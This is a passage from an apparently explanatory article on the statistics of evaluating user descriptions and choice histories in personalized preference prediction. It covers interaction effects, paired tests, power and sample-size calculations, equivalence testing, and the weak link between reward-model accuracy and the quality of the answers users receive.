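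| Ten choices and the description | 60% | −1 | Content of the description |
| Nine choices and the description | 59% | −1 | Displaced history |

A content loss can occur even when the description is true, because the predictor may apply a true statement about errands to a question about politics. If Nora reads and corrects the description and it still lowers accuracy, the predictor is probably misusing it. Scoring errands and politics separately would show where the misuse occurs.

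### Whether the two inputs help each other

A description may be worth more alongside a history than on its own, or less. The interaction measures the difference:

$$\text{interaction}=(\text{combined}-\text{history-only})-(\text{description-only}-\text{no-information}).$$

Nora's statement that she likes the same kind of answer on politics as on everything else was useful only alongside her history. If the description and the history each score 50% alone, the same as no information, and 90% together, the interaction is +40 points, which means each makes the other more useful.

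The scores that Ryan and colleagues report for SynthesizeMe give these values in percentage points:

| Model and data | Gain when added to the history | Gain when added to no information | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.00 | −2.99 | +2.99 |
| 70B, PRISM | −0.77 | −0.51 | −0.26 |
| 8B, Chatbot Arena | +2.81 | +3.69 | −0.88 |
| 8B, PRISM | −1.63 | +0.86 | −2.49 |

The only positive interaction comes from a persona that added nothing to the history. On Chatbot Arena, the 70B model did three points worse with the persona alone than with no information, and the history removed that harm. The interaction is positive because its calculation subtracts the persona's negative effect. A positive interaction shows that the inputs help each other only if the combined condition also beats each input alone.

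A description can still help when the interaction is negative. Adding its persona to the history raised the 8B model's Chatbot Arena score by 2.8 points. The interaction is negative because the persona raised the score even more on its own, as one would expect if the persona and the history overlap.

If a description is derived from the history, a perfect predictor scored by log loss cannot show a positive interaction between the two. Adding the description to the history doesn't reduce the loss, and adding it to no information reduces the loss by zero or more bits. A positive interaction therefore means that the predictor is imperfect or that the description contains information that isn't in the history.

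The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a description raises accuracy from 50% to 60% without a history and from 90% to 95% with one. The interaction is −5 percentage points in accuracy, but it is positive when measured by the share of errors removed, which is a fifth without a history and half with one.

All four values in the table are uncertain. If the four scores behind each value were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.5 on PRISM. Only the 8B result on PRISM reaches its margin, and barely. A designer deciding whether to add a description needs to know the added value, which is also easier to estimate because it depends on two scores instead of four.

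### Comparing the same cases and resampling users

In the earlier example with 500 test cases, the combined condition alone was right on 25 and the history-only condition alone was right on 15. McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for comparing two classifiers, uses only these 40 cases. If the description made no difference, either condition would be equally likely to be the right one in each of these cases. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would then occur about 15% of the time, so the two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

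Pairing the conditions case by case makes the estimate of the gain much more precise. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with about 6 points if each condition had used its own sample of 500 cases.

Both calculations treat the cases as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If a description misrepresents Nora, it may cause errors on all her test cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but increased it by only 10% on another reading test.

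One remedy is to resample whole users:

1. Draw as many users as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of each user's test cases, with the predictions from both conditions.
3. Calculate the added value for this sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues had 89 test users, so the uncertainty depends heavily on how much those 89 people differ.

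### How many comparisons a two-point gain needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent test cases. With one prediction per case in each condition, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here δ is the gain to be detected, and σ² is the variance of the difference between the two conditions on a single case. That difference is +1 if only the combined condition is right, −1 if only the history condition is right, and 0 otherwise. If exactly one condition is right on 20% of cases and the true gain is two percentage points, the variance is 0.20 − 0.02² = 0.1996.

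The two z values set the acceptable risks of error. A common choice is a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one. The values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.1996}{0.02^2}\approx 3{,}900.$$

The number of cases needed is almost proportional to how often the conditions disagree. It falls to about 2,000 if they disagree on 10% of cases and rises to about 7,800 if they disagree on 40%. It also grows when several cases come from the same user. With eight cases per user and a correlation of 0.1 between the same user's differences, a standard approximation multiplies the number by 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, giving about 6,700.

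The Chatbot Arena test is far smaller than the PRISM test. Its published scores are consistent with 284 comparisons, each judged twice by the prompted models, probably once with the answers in each order. The published margins of error, about 4 points, match 568 independent judgements. They are probably too narrow, because two judgements of the same comparison aren't independent. If two conditions choose different answers on 20% of the 284 comparisons, a gain would have to be about 7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The PRISM margins imply roughly 3,000 comparisons, which would give the same chance of detecting a gain of about 2.3 points, before allowing for users who appear more than once.

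Small tests can also get the direction wrong. On a full set of 900 questions, one method led by 1.2 points. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from those questions, the other method led in 35.8% of the draws. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which a test of 500 cases has about 25% power and a test of 2,000 has nearly 80%.

Experimenters can reduce the noise without finding more users. Miller recommends scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, or averaging several predictions for each case. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But more predictions can't make up for having too few people.

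### Testing for a tie

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To claim a tie, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the true difference probably lies inside it. The usual equivalence test does this by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls within the margin.

In the 500-case example, that interval runs from about −0.1 to +4.1 points. The experiment therefore shows neither a significant gain nor a tie within three points, though it supports a tie within five. Lin's frame-selection method had a similar result on 900 questions, with an interval from −1.2 to +3.7.

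Confirming that two conditions tie to within two points takes about 4,300 independent comparisons, if they disagree on 20% of cases and the true difference is zero. The right margin depends on the decision. If descriptions cost little to write, a service might care about a gain of half a point, which a test with a two-point margin could count as a tie.

### Picking the best of many prompts

Researchers often try several descriptions and report the best. If five descriptions add nothing and their measured gains have independent errors, each with a standard error of two points, the best of the five will appear to add 2.3 points on average. The bias is somewhat smaller when all five are compared with the same history-only baseline, because their errors are then partly correlated.

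The safest remedy is to choose the description on one group of users and measure its added value on another. In Lin's audit, one combination of methods gained 4.7 points on three sets of 200 questions. When Lin replaced the set used for development with 700 other questions, the gain fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. If all the comparisons must use the same users, researchers can use a stricter significance threshold for each, for example 1% instead of 5% for five comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes such corrections along with paired and grouped analyses.

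The choice of baseline matters too. Ryan and colleagues report that, with the 70B model, SynthesizeMe beat the best alternative prompt by 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena. The history-only version beat that prompt by the same margin, so we can't attribute any of the improvement to the persona.

### Better predictions and better answers

Even a real gain in predicting choices may not lead to better personalized answers. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested reward models adapted to individual users. They measured how often each model ranked a user's preferred answer first, then used the model's scores to guide another language model as it wrote each word fragment.

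On a set of summary preferences, researchers measured how often the guided system itself scored the preferred answer higher. The rank correlation between this rate and the reward model's accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means both measures rank the methods identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

They also had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared these with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose ranking accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles of almost the same quality. Across four sizes of language model, the correlation between ranking accuracy and word overlap with the real title was slightly negative (−0.11 to −0.15). With models of at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples of the user's preferences in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models.

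The title test has weaknesses as a measure of personal taste. The rejected title came from a different paper on a similar topic, so a model could often pick the right one by matching it to the abstract. A reward model with no information about the individual reached 85.0% accuracy, the same as the best personalized one. Scoring by word overlap also penalizes a title the researcher would have liked but didn't write. Rezk and colleagues tested only one way of using a reward model, which assumes the model can judge unfinished text.

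Ma and colleagues found a similar gap with two other methods. One used a reward model to pick the best of 16 finished answers, and the other used its scores to train the model that wrote the answers. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on Ryan and colleagues' two datasets and by the quality of the resulting answers. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.03 to 0.14. On Ma and colleagues' own benchmark, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, but with six models even 0.37 could easily be chance. The reward models had no information about the user, so the experiment didn't test whether better use of a description or history improves the answers.

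*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a pool of sampled answers often contains one that suits the user well, but a standard reward model fails to find it. A description that helped a predictor choose from such a pool could improve the answer the user gets, even if it made no difference on the older answer pairs in a benchmark. Testing this would require running the history-only and combined conditions on newly written answers and asking the users which they prefer.
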